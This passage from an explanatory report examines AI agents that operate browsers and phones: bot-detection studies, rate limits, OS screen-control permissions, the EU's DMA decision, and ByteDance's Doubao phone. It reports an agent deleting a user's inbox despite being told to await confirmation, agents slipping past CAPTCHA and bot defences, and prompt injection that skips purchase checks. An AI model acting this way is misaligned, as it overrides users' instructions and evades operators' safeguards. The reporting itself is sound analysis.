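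That perfect score comes from a site designed to bring out differences, with features such as a button that appeared only when the pointer hovered over a panel. All 30 people used a laptop belonging to the researchers, so classifiers using network data may partly have been recognising that laptop. When Kang and colleagues removed the features most likely to reveal a visitor's equipment, the F1 score for identifying people from the encryption exchange fell from 0.97 to 0.84. The behavioural score stayed perfect, but with only 30 people the true error rate could be close to 10%.

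*On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026) made a fairer comparison in one respect, because people and local agents used the same two laptops, but it did not use behaviour to tell them apart.

| Evidence | Wang and colleagues | Kang and colleagues | Fayolle and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network address | – | – | 0.54 |
| Encryption exchange | – | 0.74 | 0.42 |
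| Request timing | – | 0.85 | – |
| Request headers | – | 0.79 | – |
| Browser features | 0.82 | – | 0.93 |
| Behaviour | 0.999 | 1.00 | – |
| Everything combined | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

These F1 scores come from different agents and sites, so small gaps between the columns mean little. But the scores consistently show that network evidence is weak on its own and that most of the useful signals come from the page.

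Products on the market did worse than the researchers' classifiers. Fayolle and colleagues put copies of a site behind defences including reCAPTCHA, Turnstile and Cloudflare's free bot blocking. Two agents, OpenClaw and Claude for Chrome, got through all of them when using Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5.

One reason may be that older detectors sort visitors into only two categories, people and bots. Choudhary and colleagues trained four types of classifier to do this, then tested them on agents. Three of the four classified between 30.0% and 39.1% of the agents as people, while the fourth classified them all as bots. After the researchers added "agent" as a third category, the classifiers they retrained recognised every agent. Here too the test conditions favoured the detector, because the human recordings came from people solving CAPTCHAs, whereas the agents filled in forms and read articles. The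 classifiers may therefore have learned to tell the tasks apart.

Wang's and Kang's groups both tested agents that made no particular effort to pass as people. Neither group trained its classifier on older versions of an agent and then tested it on a newer one. Their results are good evidence that a website could have recognised these agents at the time, but weaker evidence that it could recognise newer ones.

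### How many flagged visitors are people

Even a very accurate detector can be wrong about many of the visitors it flags, because people greatly outnumber agents. Suppose agents account for 2% of a shop's one million monthly sessions, and the shop's detector catches 99% of agents and wrongly flags 1% of people.

| | Sessions | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | 20,000 | 19,800 |
| People | 980,000 | 9,800 |
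| Total | 1,000,000 | 29,600 |

A third of the flagged sessions belong to people. More generally, if agents make up a share p of sessions, and the detector catches a share r of agents and wrongly flags a share f of people, then

human share of flagged sessions = f(1 − p) / [f(1 − p) + rp]

As agents become rarer, this share approaches 100%, however good the detector is at catching them.

The harm depends on what the shop does next. If it asks flagged visitors to confirm their orders by phone, 9,800 people lose a minute each. If it cancels the orders instead, it loses many sales to people, and most of the agents it catches were also trying to buy something.

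The mistakes are also unlikely to be spread evenly across users. A password manager fills in a box without pressing any keys, and a person using voice control may click a button without moving a pointer across the page. An error rate of 1% could mean that everyone has a small chance of trouble on each visit, or that a few disabled customers have trouble every time.

### How much agent traffic there is

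In late 2026, 2% would have been a high share of visitors for AI agents on most sites. Packer (2026) counted 9.8 million visitors over 30 days in *Only 1 in 500 Visitors Is an AI Agent (So Far)* and found that 0.2% were AI agents browsing on a person's behalf. Other bots made up 44% of visitors, and excluding them raised the agents' share to 0.35%.

If agents made up 0.35% of sessions, the same detector would flag 3,465 agents and 9,965 people in every million sessions, so about three in four flagged visitors would be human. To reduce that share to one in a hundred, the detector could wrongly flag only about one person in 28,000. None of the laboratory studies had enough people to measure an error rate that low.

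Packer runs a service that detects agents, so a small number does not help his business. However, his sample was a few dozen customers, and any such count misses agents that the detector doesn't recognise. It can also include people by mistake. A detector that wrongly flagged one person in 500 would report an agent share of 0.2% on a site with no agents.

The much larger figures in circulation usually count all bots. Fortune (2026) reported that bots made 57.5% of webpage requests in June by Cloudflare's count, while the technology group Thales put bot traffic at 53%. No company sees the whole web, and there is no standard method for counting bots. Benjamin (2026), in *AI bots now account for 13% of all web traffic*, gives a narrower figure from the data company 51Degrees. Even that figure includes crawlers that collect pages for AI companies, which have little in common with an agent that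 a customer sends to buy something. According to Cloudflare's *Content Independence Day, one year on*, 52% of the requests from crawlers it could classify in June were for training AI.

Agent traffic is growing quickly from this small base. On the sites that the security company HUMAN Security protects, October's traffic was 2.6 times September's and about eight times August's, according to *AI agent traffic is now a two-company town* (Rijo, 2026). *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that DataDome, another security company, saw a rise of only 41.5% in the third quarter. The two companies protect different sites and cover different months, so the figures don't necessarily conflict.

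Most of the October growth came from Muse, a personal agent with its own browser that Meta launched in the United States on 8 September. By October, Muse accounted for 59% of agent requests on HUMAN Security's sites.

Rapid changes in which agents people use are a problem for a classifier that recognises the agents it was trained on. In June, according to HUMAN Security, Perplexity's Comet accounted for 47.6% of agent traffic and OpenAI's Atlas for 16.5%. Both were among the seven agents in the Davis experiment. OpenAI shut Atlas down on 9 August. By October, Comet's share had fallen to 3.6%, and most agent traffic came from Muse, which none of the four research groups had tested. The general differences between people and automation software may well carry over to Muse, but the published scores can't confirm it.

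Agents still mostly browse. In October, 85% of their requests went to product and search pages and 1.9% to checkout, though the number of checkout requests had roughly doubled in a month. Packer cites a Microsoft study in which 25% of agent sessions reached a checkout. Both findings can be true because a single session can include dozens of page requests, with only one or two at checkout.

Website operators have become stricter with agents. HUMAN Security's customers blocked 8.2% of agent traffic in April and nearly 9% in May, according to PPC Land, and 21.9% in August, according to HUMAN Security's *State of Agentic Traffic* (2026). These percentages cover only visitors that the company identified as agents, so they don't show how many people the same rules turned away.

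### What a rate limit counts

Without reliable detection, a shop can't give agents an allowance of their own, so it has to count something else.

| The limit counts requests or actions by | What it does well | What changes with computer-use agents |
|---|---|---|
| API key | Separates one program from another | An agent on the screen presents no key |
| Network address | Slows down a single machine, even without a login | A local agent shares its user's address, and a cloud agent may share one with strangers |
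| Account | Divides capacity fairly between customers | The agent uses up its owner's allowance, and many modest accounts can add up to a heavy load |
| Action | Caps one costly or risky act, such as an order or a failed login | Very little, as long as accounts are hard to create in bulk |

Rate limits by IP address were already crude because a family, an office or thousands of a mobile operator's customers can share one address, so a strict limit penalises some users for what others do. In tests by Fayolle and colleagues, ChatGPT Agent always arrived from the same network, while the cloud versions of Browser Use and Skyvern arrived from 35 and 34 networks respectively. A shop that limits ChatGPT Agent's addresses may therefore cut off many unrelated customers, while limiting any one address used by the other two agents would do little to slow them.

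Limits on specific actions are the most reliable because they apply to the result. A server that locks an account after five wrong passwords does so whether a person, a script or an agent typed them.

### Ten thousand agents checking one page

Suppose a kettle has sold out, and 10,000 customers each tell an agent to buy one when it is back in stock. Each agent loads the product page every five minutes.

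Each account makes 12 loads an hour, or 288 a day. Together the 10,000 accounts make 2.88 million loads a day, an average of 33 a second. If the same customers had each looked twice a day themselves, the shop would have served 20,000 loads, so the agents have multiplied the traffic by 144. The peaks could be much higher than the average, because if all the agents run on the five-minute mark, 10,000 loads arrive almost at once.

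No single customer has done anything unusual. A person comparing kettles can easily open 12 pages in a few minutes, so an hourly limit low enough to stop the agents would also stop ordinary shoppers. The shop could switch to a daily limit, since hardly anybody looks at one product 100 times in a day. That would cut the total to one million loads, which is still 50 times the human figure. The limit would also work only for logged-in customers, and most shops let people view product pages without logging in.

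Behavioural detection is least useful on short visits, such as when an agent opens one page to check whether a kettle is in stock, types nothing and leaves. In MARK's tests, the combined evidence reached an F1 of just over 0.6 after three requests, while request timing alone reached only about 0.3 in the early part of a visit. Even over a whole visit, timing recognised people with an F1 of only 0.54. A shop will have much better evidence by the time an agent fills in a delivery address, but most agent traffic ends before that point.

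The European banks' cap of four background requests a day would reduce the kettle traffic to 40,000 loads. But that cap relies on licensed firms to report whether the customer is present, and a shop has no reliable source for that information.

The shop can, however, reduce the resources each visit uses or make the visits unnecessary. It can serve the page from a stored copy that it refreshes every minute, so that most loads never reach the stock database. It can offer an alert when the kettle returns, which replaces 2.88 million loads with 10,000 messages. Or it can offer agents a stock API with a more generous allowance than the website gives them, since an API reply of a few words uses less bandwidth than a page full of photographs.

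Cost may limit the use of agents for a while. Fayolle and colleagues point out that an agent needs a full browser and an advanced model, so it is more expensive to run than a simple scraper, though they expect the gap to narrow. Agents are 0.2% of visitors, which is not yet a serious load on most sites. The kettle example describes what could happen to a popular page, or to many pages if the growth of autumn 2026 continues.

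### Limits that still bind and limits that don't

When the kettle is back in stock, the shop's other limits matter more. Suppose the shop has 500 kettles and allows two per account, whether the buyer is a person or an agent. At least 250 customers will get one. This protection depends on how well the shop controls new accounts, because a reseller with 250 accounts could buy all 500.

Stock holds need similar care. Many ticket sellers and some shops reserve an item while a customer pays. Five hundred agents could each put a kettle in a basket while comparing prices elsewhere, and the shop would list the kettle as sold out before selling any. The shop can release each kettle after ten minutes and refuse the same account a second hold for an hour. Both rules work equally well on people and agents.

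A server-side quota caps the total work that part of a system will accept, regardless of who asks. If the shop limits the kettle page to 20 loads a second, its servers will survive the agents' average of 33. But the shop must turn away about 40% of the loads, and because it can't tell which ones come from people, it may turn away human customers too.

Rate limits that relied on human patience lose their purpose when agents send the messages. Suppose a marketplace lets each buyer send sellers 20 messages a day. With 10,000 buyers, the rule permits 200,000 messages a day, but buyers who write once a week send only about 1,400. The marketplace chose 20 to stop the occasional nuisance, and everyone else stayed far below it because writing to sellers is tedious. If every buyer's agent starts asking 20 sellers for a quote each day, sellers receive about 140 times as many messages without anyone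 breaking the rule. The marketplace could cut the cap to two, but that would also stop a person who has a good reason to write to five sellers in one afternoon. Alternatively, it could charge for messages above the first few or let sellers decide how many they want to receive.

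## Operating-system permissions for reading the screen and sending input

A shop has to infer from traffic and behaviour that software is clicking. The operating system on the customer's laptop or phone has better evidence, because every click passes through it and it can usually tell whether a click came from the hardware or from a program. To work in other programs, an agent must be able to read their windows and send them input, and the operating system can block either ability. If it blocks only input, the agent can describe a kettle to the customer but can't order it.

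Some agents don't need permission from the user's operating system to read the screen or send input. A cloud agent runs on its provider's machine, where the provider can grant it any permission. An extension such as Claude for Chrome works inside the browser and relies on the browser's permissions. Operating-system permissions matter most for agents that use desktop programs and phone apps.

### Five systems compared

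| System | Reading other programs' windows | Sending them input events |
|---|---|---|
| Android | With the user's consent, through screen capture or an accessibility service | With the user's consent, through an accessibility service; a more direct route is reserved for system software |
| iOS | Only while the user broadcasts the screen | No route for ordinary apps |
| macOS | With the Screen Recording or Accessibility permission | With the Accessibility permission |
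| Windows | Open to ordinary programs | Open, except towards programs with higher privileges |
| Linux under Wayland | Through a system dialog, on the main desktops | Through a system dialog, on the main desktops |

Windows is the most permissive of the five. An ordinary program can take a screenshot or send a click without permission. Since Vista, however, Windows has blocked programs from sending input to programs that run with higher privileges. An ordinary agent therefore can't approve the prompt that grants administrator rights. But browsers and accounting programs usually run at the same privilege level as the agent, so the rule does not protect them.

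In late 2025 Microsoft began previewing a Windows feature that separates agents from their users. Once an administrator turns it on, an agent gets its own Windows account and an "agent workspace", a second desktop session that runs beside the user's. Windows can then limit which folders the agent opens and log its actions under its own account, much as companies do with unattended office bots. The separation doesn't extend beyond the computer, so an online shop still sees only the customer's login.

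On a Mac, a program needs two permissions from the owner to read the screen and send input. Screen Recording lets it capture images of other windows, and Accessibility lets it read the accessibility tree and send input. Once granted, each permission covers all other programs on the Mac, so the owner can't use them to give an agent access to the calendar but not the mail.

Linux used to be as open as Windows, because the old X11 display system let any program watch and control the others. Wayland, its replacement, gives each program access only to its own window and the input meant for it. An agent that needs more access asks through a "portal", and the desktop shows the user a dialog that can offer to share a single window. A program with administrator rights can avoid the dialog by creating a virtual keyboard and mouse.

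iOS is the strictest. Apple (2026) describes its approach in a submission to the European Commission: each app runs in a sealed compartment, or sandbox, and can neither see into another app nor control it. Testers can send taps through Apple's app-testing framework, as the OS-Omni researchers did, but an agent from the App Store can't.

### Android's accessibility service

Android gives downloaded apps more access than iOS does. With the user's consent, an app can record the screen, but this doesn't let it tap anything. The INJECT_EVENTS permission allows taps in any app, but Android reserves it for software signed with the phone manufacturer's key, such as ByteDance's agent on the Doubao phone. The accessibility service lets an app both read the screen and tap in other apps, and any app can ask the user to turn it on.

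Google built Android's accessibility service for people who can't use a touchscreen in the usual way. When a blind user touches a button, Android reports the element under the finger to the screen reader, which reads out its label, such as "Pay now, button". If the user then double-taps, the screen reader has Android press the button. The screen reader has to work in every app, including banking apps, because blind people need to use them too.

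Malware has used the same powers. According to Apple, the banking trojan SharkBot used the service to read other apps, intercept one-time codes and fill in transfers in genuine banking apps. Apple has an interest in making Android look unsafe, but it relies here on work by the security firm NCC Group, which found SharkBot in Google's Play store in 2022. To the bank, such a transfer comes from the customer's phone, app and login. An agent paying a bill takes similar steps, but at the customer's request.

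Google's rules for apps in the Play store have become stricter. Under the 2024 rules, assistants and automation tools did not count as accessibility tools, but they could use the accessibility service if they explained why and obtained the user's consent. Since 28 January 2026, the policy has expressly banned any use of the service that lets an app "autonomously initiate, plan, and execute actions or decisions". Apps may still follow a fixed, human-written script. Google presents the ban as a clarification of existing rules, and says that apps using the service autonomously can change settings without permission, get around privacy controls and act without the user's knowledge.

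An AI agent from the Play store therefore can't use the service to shop for its owner, but a script that presses the same buttons in a fixed order may be acceptable. The policy doesn't apply to apps that people install from elsewhere. For many of those, Android makes the owner change an extra setting first, which slows down only impulsive users.

Since Android 14, app makers have also been able to protect part of a screen by marking it as sensitive, which hides it from any accessibility service not declared as a tool for disabled people. Google checks that declaration for apps in the Play store, but malware from elsewhere can carry a false declaration.

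Android also has an optional Advanced Protection mode for people who expect to be attacked. In February 2026 Google was testing a stricter version, according to Android Authority's *Android's Advanced Protection Mode now targets your favorite customization, automation apps* (2026). This version lets the owner grant accessibility access only to declared accessibility tools, and revokes it from other apps that already have it. That would block agents that rely on this access, along with many harmless apps that customise the phone.

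### Six Chinese phones

Google Play's policy has little force in China, where phone makers run their own app stores and the government blocks Google. *China's Agentic AI Controversy* (Sacks, 2026) describes what happened when manufacturers there added AI assistants to their phones. The Nanfang Compliance Technology Research Institute, a think tank affiliated with a Chinese media group, examined six phones and interviewed manufacturers, engineers and legal scholars.

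The researchers found that the assistants turned on accessibility access and used it without notifying the user. This let them see everything on the screen, including bank card passwords and chat logs, and click, long-press and swipe. Some phones turned the access off after the task. Others turned it on to order a car through the ride-hailing app Didi and left it on afterwards.

Privacy experts told the institute that users should get a notice that asks for consent before the access begins and a switch to monitor and end it. The study called the situation on the phones "rather chaotic".

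These findings show what the assistants could access, not that a manufacturer stored anyone's password. They also expose a weakness in consent screens, which restrict an app only if it can't grant itself the permission. A manufacturer controls both the assistant and the settings page, so its assistant can skip a step that a downloaded app must complete.

### Why the permissions are coarse

Even a clear consent screen gives the user few choices. In early 2026, 9to5Google found a new permission called "Screen automation" in a test version of Android. According to its description, it lets an app view and operate other apps, even in the background. The user can choose to always allow this, be asked each time, or never allow it.

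The same permission covers reading a menu, ordering lunch and sending money. The operating system can't easily separate these actions, because it handles the taps while the app determines what each tap does. Identical taps on "Continue" may open the next page or transfer €400. The system might read the button's label, but the label may not include the amount, and an app could draw the button as a picture with no label.

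OAuth scopes and European payment approvals can be narrower than operating-system permissions because the shop's or bank's own server enforces them and has the details of the transaction. An operating system doesn't have those details unless the app supplies them.

Asking the user to approve every tap would not help much, because placing an order can take dozens of taps and people would soon approve them without looking. Wang Yuan, a Chinese scholar of data law whom Sacks cites, wants consent to adapt as an agent's use of data changes, but warns that pop-ups become ineffective when there are too many.

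### Narrower permissions on Android

Google has built a more limited form of screen control for assistants. Google's *Android Computer Control* describes a framework for assistants that the manufacturer installs before selling the phone. It works as follows:

1. The assistant, which must hold a special system permission, requests a session for up to six apps.
2. Android asks the user whether the assistant may operate them.
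3. Android runs the apps on a virtual display, out of the user's way. The assistant takes screenshots of them and sends taps, swipes and text.
4. The assistant hands control back when the user needs to do something, such as confirm a payment.

The framework allows only one session at a time. Gemini, Google's assistant, uses it on some phones. According to 9to5Google's *Gemini automation on Pixel 10, S26 can book rides and place orders*, Gemini can't reach the rest of the phone from the virtual window, but it uses the cloud to process what the window shows. A delivery address on the screen may therefore leave the phone.

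Google also restricts which apps Gemini can operate. It started in March 2026 with six food and ride-hailing apps. *Google’s hidden list of 134 apps that support Gemini task automation* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that by 12 November, Google's servers were sending a list of 114 apps to phones with the current Android release, and that a test version of Android had 20 more. Each entry includes the app's signing certificate, so a counterfeit of a listed app does not qualify.

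Siddiqui asked Gemini to order a meal through the Indian delivery app Zomato, which is on Google's list of apps that Gemini can use. Gemini found the restaurant and the dish, chose the portion size, filled the basket and left the payment to him. Gemini can't order through Zomato's rival Swiggy, which is not on the list. An app may be missing because Google wants to test it first or because the company behind it prefers to stay off. Still, if many people order through Gemini, a place on the list could be worth a great deal to a delivery company.

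Within a permitted app, the safeguards depend mostly on Gemini. Google's *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps* says Gemini may pause and have the user take over to enter a password or complete a purchase. Gemini also aims to ask before sending a message or changing a delivery address. Chen Tianhao of Tsinghua University has proposed a similar rule for China, possibly as a legal requirement, that an agent must return control to the user when it detects a risky action.

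These pauses are less dependable than the list of apps because Android can check an app's certificate against a list, but Gemini has to recognise that a button completes a purchase. Google warns that Gemini may buy something without permission, and that instructions hidden in an app or email could make it skip the confirmation. On its help page, Google holds the user responsible for Gemini's mistakes. There is also a rate limit, set by Google rather than the shop, on how many automated tasks a user can request each day.

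Android is also getting a page that is meant to list every agent that can access information or act within apps. Android Authority found it in a test version of Android 17. The page could help the phone's owner notice an agent they had forgotten, but it would not inform the shop.

### Functions that apps declare

Apps can also let an assistant act without using the screen. In February 2026, Google introduced AppFunctions, which lets an app's developer declare functions that an assistant may call (McCullough, 2026, *The Intelligent OS*). If a Galaxy S26 user asks Gemini for pictures of their cat, Gemini calls a function in Samsung's Gallery app and displays the photos it returns, without having to open the app and scroll.

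According to Google's *Overview of AppFunctions*, Android has a built-in registry of app functions, and a program needs a specific permission to find and call them. Apple's comparable system, App Intents, lets apps offer actions to Siri and the Shortcuts app.

Declared functions restore much of what an API provides. A shop's app could offer functions to search for kettles and fill a basket, but none for payment. The app receives a named request instead of a tap at screen coordinates, so it can check the request, ask for confirmation or count it against a limit. Because only software calls these functions, the app doesn't have to work out whether a person or a program made the request.

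The developer has to write and maintain these functions, and may prefer that customers open the app and see its advertisements. The connection to Gemini was still in private preview in May 2026. McCullough presents screen automation as the way to reach apps without an integration, and says it requires no work from their developers.

An agent that can still use the screen can do whatever an app's functions leave out. Google has ruled this out in one case. Gemini can reach some apps through a direct integration called Connected Apps, and Google says screen automation won't work on those apps. A similar rule for AppFunctions would limit Gemini to the functions a developer chose, but the operating system would have to enforce the rule to limit other assistants too.

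### Google's assistant and its rivals

On a standard Android phone, ChatGPT and Claude can't do what Gemini does. Google Play's policy keeps them from using the accessibility service to act autonomously, and Computer Control is closed to assistants users download. According to Google's documentation, a manufacturer could preload a rival assistant, but the European Commission says Computer Control is currently reserved for Google's own services.

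Google announced Gemini's screen automation four weeks after its stricter accessibility policy took effect. The timing looks convenient for Google, although it had published the policy the previous October. Computer Control avoids several of the dangers the policy describes by prompting the user, showing the work in progress and confining the assistant to chosen apps. Google still has to justify why a rival can't work under the same restrictions.

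Article 6(7) of the EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) requires the largest platforms, called gatekeepers, to give other companies' services the same access to operating-system features as their own services have. The European Commission opened proceedings on 27 January 2026 to specify what Google must do for AI services, and adopted a binding decision on 16 July. The decision covers 11 Android features, including screen automation and declared functions, according to the Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*. Google must provide access free of charge, including on other manufacturers' phones.

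About 60% of mobile users in Europe have an Android phone. Bruegel (2026), an economics think tank, argues that assistants are becoming the main way people write messages, plan trips and shop. If so, a company with a better model could still lose to Gemini because Gemini can book a taxi and the company's assistant can only recommend one. An Android developer for the smart-home software Home Assistant, whom the Commission had consulted, welcomed the decision in *A big win for Android interoperability* (2026).

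Apple raised serious security objections in May, in response to a draft. It argued that sandboxing limits the damage a compromised app can do, and that an app able to control others removes this protection. It cited a test in which all 13 leading models were vulnerable to instructions hidden in ordinary emails, documents or code. It also described how the agent OpenClaw deleted the inbox of a director at Meta who had told it to wait for confirmation. Apple wants a rival assistant's requests to the user's apps to go through the operating system's own agent, which would check each one against what the user asked for. This would protect users, but every rival would depend on an agent built by Apple or Google.

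The final decision addressed part of this criticism. Google may require assistants to meet security and privacy standards before they get access to screen automation and four other sensitive features. Google or an independent certifier will assess the assistants and must decide within four weeks of an application.

Google still objects to the decision. In *Balancing Interoperability and Security in the Age of AI*, Kleidermacher and Liderman (2026) say it requires a way for users to bypass certification and give any app screen automation. They call such loopholes "a gift to scammers", who already talk victims through their phone's settings. SharkBot and similar malware make that a realistic worry. But without a bypass, phone owners could not run an uncertified open-source agent, even if they fully understood the risk.

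Kleidermacher and Liderman also say independent certifiers could admit an assistant without any oversight by Google. But according to Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a legal analysis of the decision, Google approves the certifiers, can revoke a certification, and can suspend an assistant on evidence that it may cause severe and immediate harm. The two accounts are compatible if Google approves the certifiers but does not review each of their decisions in advance.

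The analysis makes nearly the opposite complaint, that Google has kept too much control. The five restricted features are among those a rival needs most, and some of the conditions are vague. For example, an assistant may have to be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks", but there is no agreed test for this. In an earlier decision on Apple, the Commission said that a gatekeeper can't justify restrictions merely by saying it doesn't trust other companies.

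An assistant that can read and operate every app could do great damage, which justifies certification. That danger is a weaker reason to put Google in charge, since Gemini is vulnerable to the same hidden instructions. Google replies that it and the manufacturers have the best information about threats and are accountable to users. It probably has better information than an outside laboratory, but it also profits when a rival fails certification. European payment law avoided this conflict by having public supervisors issue licenses instead of the banks.

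Google appealed to the EU's court in Luxembourg on 29 September, saying the decision would "weaken vital security protections on Android", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Google appeals against EU order to share data*. An appeal does not by itself suspend a Commission decision, so Google must still publish draft certification terms by 1 February 2027 and accept applications from 1 May. Gemini keeps its advantage until Google opens the features, which it must do by 1 August, with a year longer for one voice feature.

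The decision covers the apps that assistants will operate in less detail. As the European Commission describes it, assistants may call functions that both the app and the user have chosen to make available, which amounts to double authorisation. For screen automation, the Commission mentions only the user's consent. If a delivery company refuses to declare an ordering function, assistants may therefore still order through its screens unless the company can detect and block them.

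## The Doubao phone and the apps that refused it

Doubao, an assistant from TikTok's owner ByteDance, could operate Chinese apps through the screen without their makers' permission. The phone maker ZTE built it into the operating system of its Nubia M153. Within days of the phone's launch in December 2025, WeChat and other large apps were logging owners out or obstructing their use, and ByteDance withdrew some of the assistant's functions. In September 2026, ByteDance returned with a second phone and a formal procedure for apps to refuse the assistant, which more than 150 apps used.

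### Five days in December

The M153 went on sale on 1 December for 3,499 yuan, about $495, as an engineering prototype for developers and people in the industry. Its main attraction was that the assistant could operate other companies' apps. If the owner asked for milk tea, the assistant tried to open a delivery app, find the drink, pick a branch and fill in the order, leaving the payment to the owner, according to Fu (符, 2026), in *突发！豆包想操纵手机，被腾讯和阿里们集体“封杀”*.

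The assistant held INJECT_EVENTS, Android's reserved permission for sending taps to any app, according to industry technicians cited by Lv, Li and Zheng in *WeChat, Some Chinese Banking Apps Block Access to ByteDance's New AI Agent*. INJECT_EVENTS covers only input, but a manufacturer can also give system software access to the screen. An analyst at the research firm Counterpoint explained in *豆包挖穿了谁的“护城河”* (2025) that ZTE developed the underlying system and ByteDance developed the layer users see. GeekPark's *第一款AI手机，被半个互联网“拒”了* (2026) reports that the assistant could also work in the background, whereas an ordinary accessibility tool occupies the screen.

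On 2 December, some owners who had let the assistant operate WeChat were logged out, with a message about an abnormal login environment. ByteDance switched off the WeChat function the next day. Users of the shopping app Taobao also reported login problems and human-verification tests. On 5 December, ByteDance restricted the assistant in financial apps, games and apps that pay users small rewards for activity, and proposed working out rules with app makers.

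WeChat denied doing anything in particular and suggested that users had triggered its existing security controls. That is plausible, because a system designed to catch account thieves might well react to a new phone operated by software. But a company that had decided to block a rival would also have reason to give this explanation. Sacks describes WeChat, Taobao and Alipay as having blocked the phone, but what users saw does not show whether WeChat's controls reacted automatically or somebody had changed them. The evidence is clearer for Agricultural Bank of China and China Construction Bank. Their apps had evidently detected the assistant, because they warned users to turn it off before continuing.

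ByteDance's Doubao team confirmed that the assistant used INJECT_EVENTS but denied any hacking. It said that users had to authorise the assistant first, that the assistant would not make payments or pass identity checks for them, and that ByteDance would not store screen content in the cloud for training. The last promise does not rule out sending screen content to the cloud for other purposes. According to Sacks, a widely shared video, since removed, showed a user finding their bank balance on other devices signed in to Doubao. If the video was genuine, at least some of what the assistant read had left the phone.

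### How an app can resist the phone it runs on

An app on the M153 could not rely on the operating system to keep the assistant out, but it had other defences.

An app could check the device. Android tells an app the phone's model, and the app may be able to detect particular software. Attestation would confirm that the M153 was a genuine phone running ZTE's own system, and the app could then refuse it for that reason. This is easy to do and hard for the owner to get around, but it would block owners who never use the assistant as well as those who use it all day.

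Checking the taps is more precise but less reliable. Android gives apps details of each touch, such as its pressure and contact size. Software with the INJECT_EVENTS permission can supply these values, so a carefully faked tap may look like a real one. The app then has to look for patterns over time, such as very regular pauses.

Large apps usually combine such signals with the network address, the account's history and what the user is trying to do, and their servers turn these into a risk score. An app may let someone read a menu on an unfamiliar phone but not change a password. As the score rises, the app can demand a test, end the session, refuse a payment or suspend the account. Suspension is the strongest measure because the account is on the app company's server, and no phone permission can restore it. A suspended WeChat user may lose their contacts and means of payment as well as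 the assistant.

An incident in September 2026 suggests how blunt these defences can be. On the evening of the 24th, Tencent's game *Honor of Kings* showed warnings about the device to owners of ByteDance's second phone, the Nubia NaviX Ultra, when they signed in, and logged them out. ByteDance said that its assistant had performed no operations on Tencent's game systems and that Tencent had not given it a clear answer. It advised owners to stop trying to log in for the time being. The cause was still unconfirmed in mid-October, according to Yicai Global's *WeChat, Taobao, Honor of Kings Among 151 Apps to Reject Doubao Phone Assistant*.

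Tencent forbids unauthorised third-party software, plug-ins or systems in its games, as Lv (吕, 2026) notes in *151款应用拒绝接入豆包手机助手，微信、淘宝、王者荣耀、DeepSeek在列*. The rule is reasonable, because a program that taps faster than a person spoils the game for other players. But if ByteDance's account is right, the game blocked people who were playing by hand.

### A procedure for saying no

ByteDance released the consumer version of its assistant on 14 September 2026, and the NaviX Ultra went on sale two days later from 5,999 yuan. The Screen Automation Execution Protocol (SAEP) came with them. It is a set of rules that lets developers declare what the assistant may do inside their apps. Yan (闫, 2026) gives the fullest description in *豆包手机，先踩了一脚刹车*, a magazine article favourable to ByteDance.

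A developer can refuse the assistant entirely or set limits by app, page and intended action. Luo Yidan (罗亦丹, 2026) adds in *豆包手机公布拒绝操作应用清单，腾讯阿里快手美团关联生态应用榜上有名* that a developer can limit screenshots, simulated input and changes to content separately. A forum could let the assistant read posts but not publish or delete them. A shop could let the assistant browse its catalogue but bar it from the daily sign-in that earns customers coupons. Developers either fill in a form or ask ByteDance by email to configure the permissions for them.

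Suppose a delivery app allows the assistant to read menus and fill a basket, but not to request refunds. Its customer asks the assistant to order dumplings and then to get the money back for last week's cold soup. SAEP would handle both tasks in the same way:

1. The assistant asks the system for a screenshot of a page or for a tap on it.
2. A policy module considers four things: which agent is asking, the system's own security baseline, the app's declaration, and whether the user has authorised the action.
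3. The module makes one decision, and the system carries it out at the point where software gets access to the screen or sends input.
4. The system logs which agent made the request, when, for which app page, what it asked to do, which policy applied and what happened.

The agent adds the dumplings to the basket. The refund fails at the second step because the app's declaration prohibits it, so the customer has to request it by hand. The customer's consent cannot override the declaration, because ByteDance has promised not to operate an app that has refused.

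The most important part of SAEP's design is that the system enforces it, so a forbidden tap should fail even if the model attempts it. Gemini's pauses before purchases, by contrast, depend on the model's judgement. The app's developer still has to trust ByteDance and ZTE, which control the phone's software and benefit if the assistant succeeds. The logs could help settle disputes about a particular order if the developer or an independent auditor can read them.

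SAEP differs here from the restrictions of December 2025, when ByteDance decided which kinds of app its assistant would avoid and app makers had no formal way to reply. It also distinguishes among pages and actions that an ordinary Android permission treats alike. But the system can bar the assistant from a refund button only if it can identify that button. A declaration that covers a whole app is much easier to enforce than one that depends on what a tap will do.

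### Thirty days, and then silence means yes

For the first 30 days, ByteDance treated a developer's silence as a refusal, so the assistant could operate only the phone's system apps, ZTE's and ByteDance's own apps, and the few others whose developers had agreed. After 14 October, it treated silence as permission. ByteDance said it would open the remaining apps to the assistant gradually, based on its assessment of their risk, and that developers could still refuse at any time. It promises to act on a refusal within three working days, according to Yicai Global.

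Because of the notice period, M153 owners lost functions they already had. After 14 September the assistant would no longer hail them a taxi or order their takeaway, and several told Yan that they had got out of the habit of doing these things by hand. They had bought the phone for this feature and had authorised the assistant to use it. This time ByteDance, rather than WeChat or ZTE, had switched it off, to give app makers time to respond.

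The default is practical because thousands of small developers will never answer an email about screen automation, and an assistant that needed permission from each of them could do very little. Most may have no objection. But the default also treats developers who have never heard of SAEP as having agreed once a deadline passes, and the company that benefits sets that deadline. Gemini's screen automation works only in apps on Google's list, whereas Doubao can operate a new Chinese app unless its developer objects or ByteDance excludes it as too risky.

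### The list

On 14 October, ByteDance published a list of apps that had refused the Doubao phone. Li (李, 2026) counted 151 apps that morning, including 65 tied to Tencent and 23 tied to Alibaba, in *151款第三方应用拒绝接入豆包手机助手*. ByteDance added to the list during the day, and it had 155 entries by night. China Ningbo Net's *腾讯、阿里、美团……155款应用拒绝了豆包手机* (2026) breaks these down by company.

| Company | Apps refusing | Examples |
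|---|---|---|
| Tencent and affiliates | 66 | WeChat, QQ, Tencent Meeting, *Honor of Kings* |
| Alibaba and affiliates | 23 | Taobao, Alipay, the map app Amap |
| Kuaishou and affiliates | 14 | Kuaishou's short-video apps, Kling AI |
| Meituan and affiliates | 11 | Food delivery and local services |
| Ezviz and affiliates | 7 | Home security cameras |
| Others | 34 | DeepSeek, Kimi, Pinduoduo, several banks, the three big telecoms operators |

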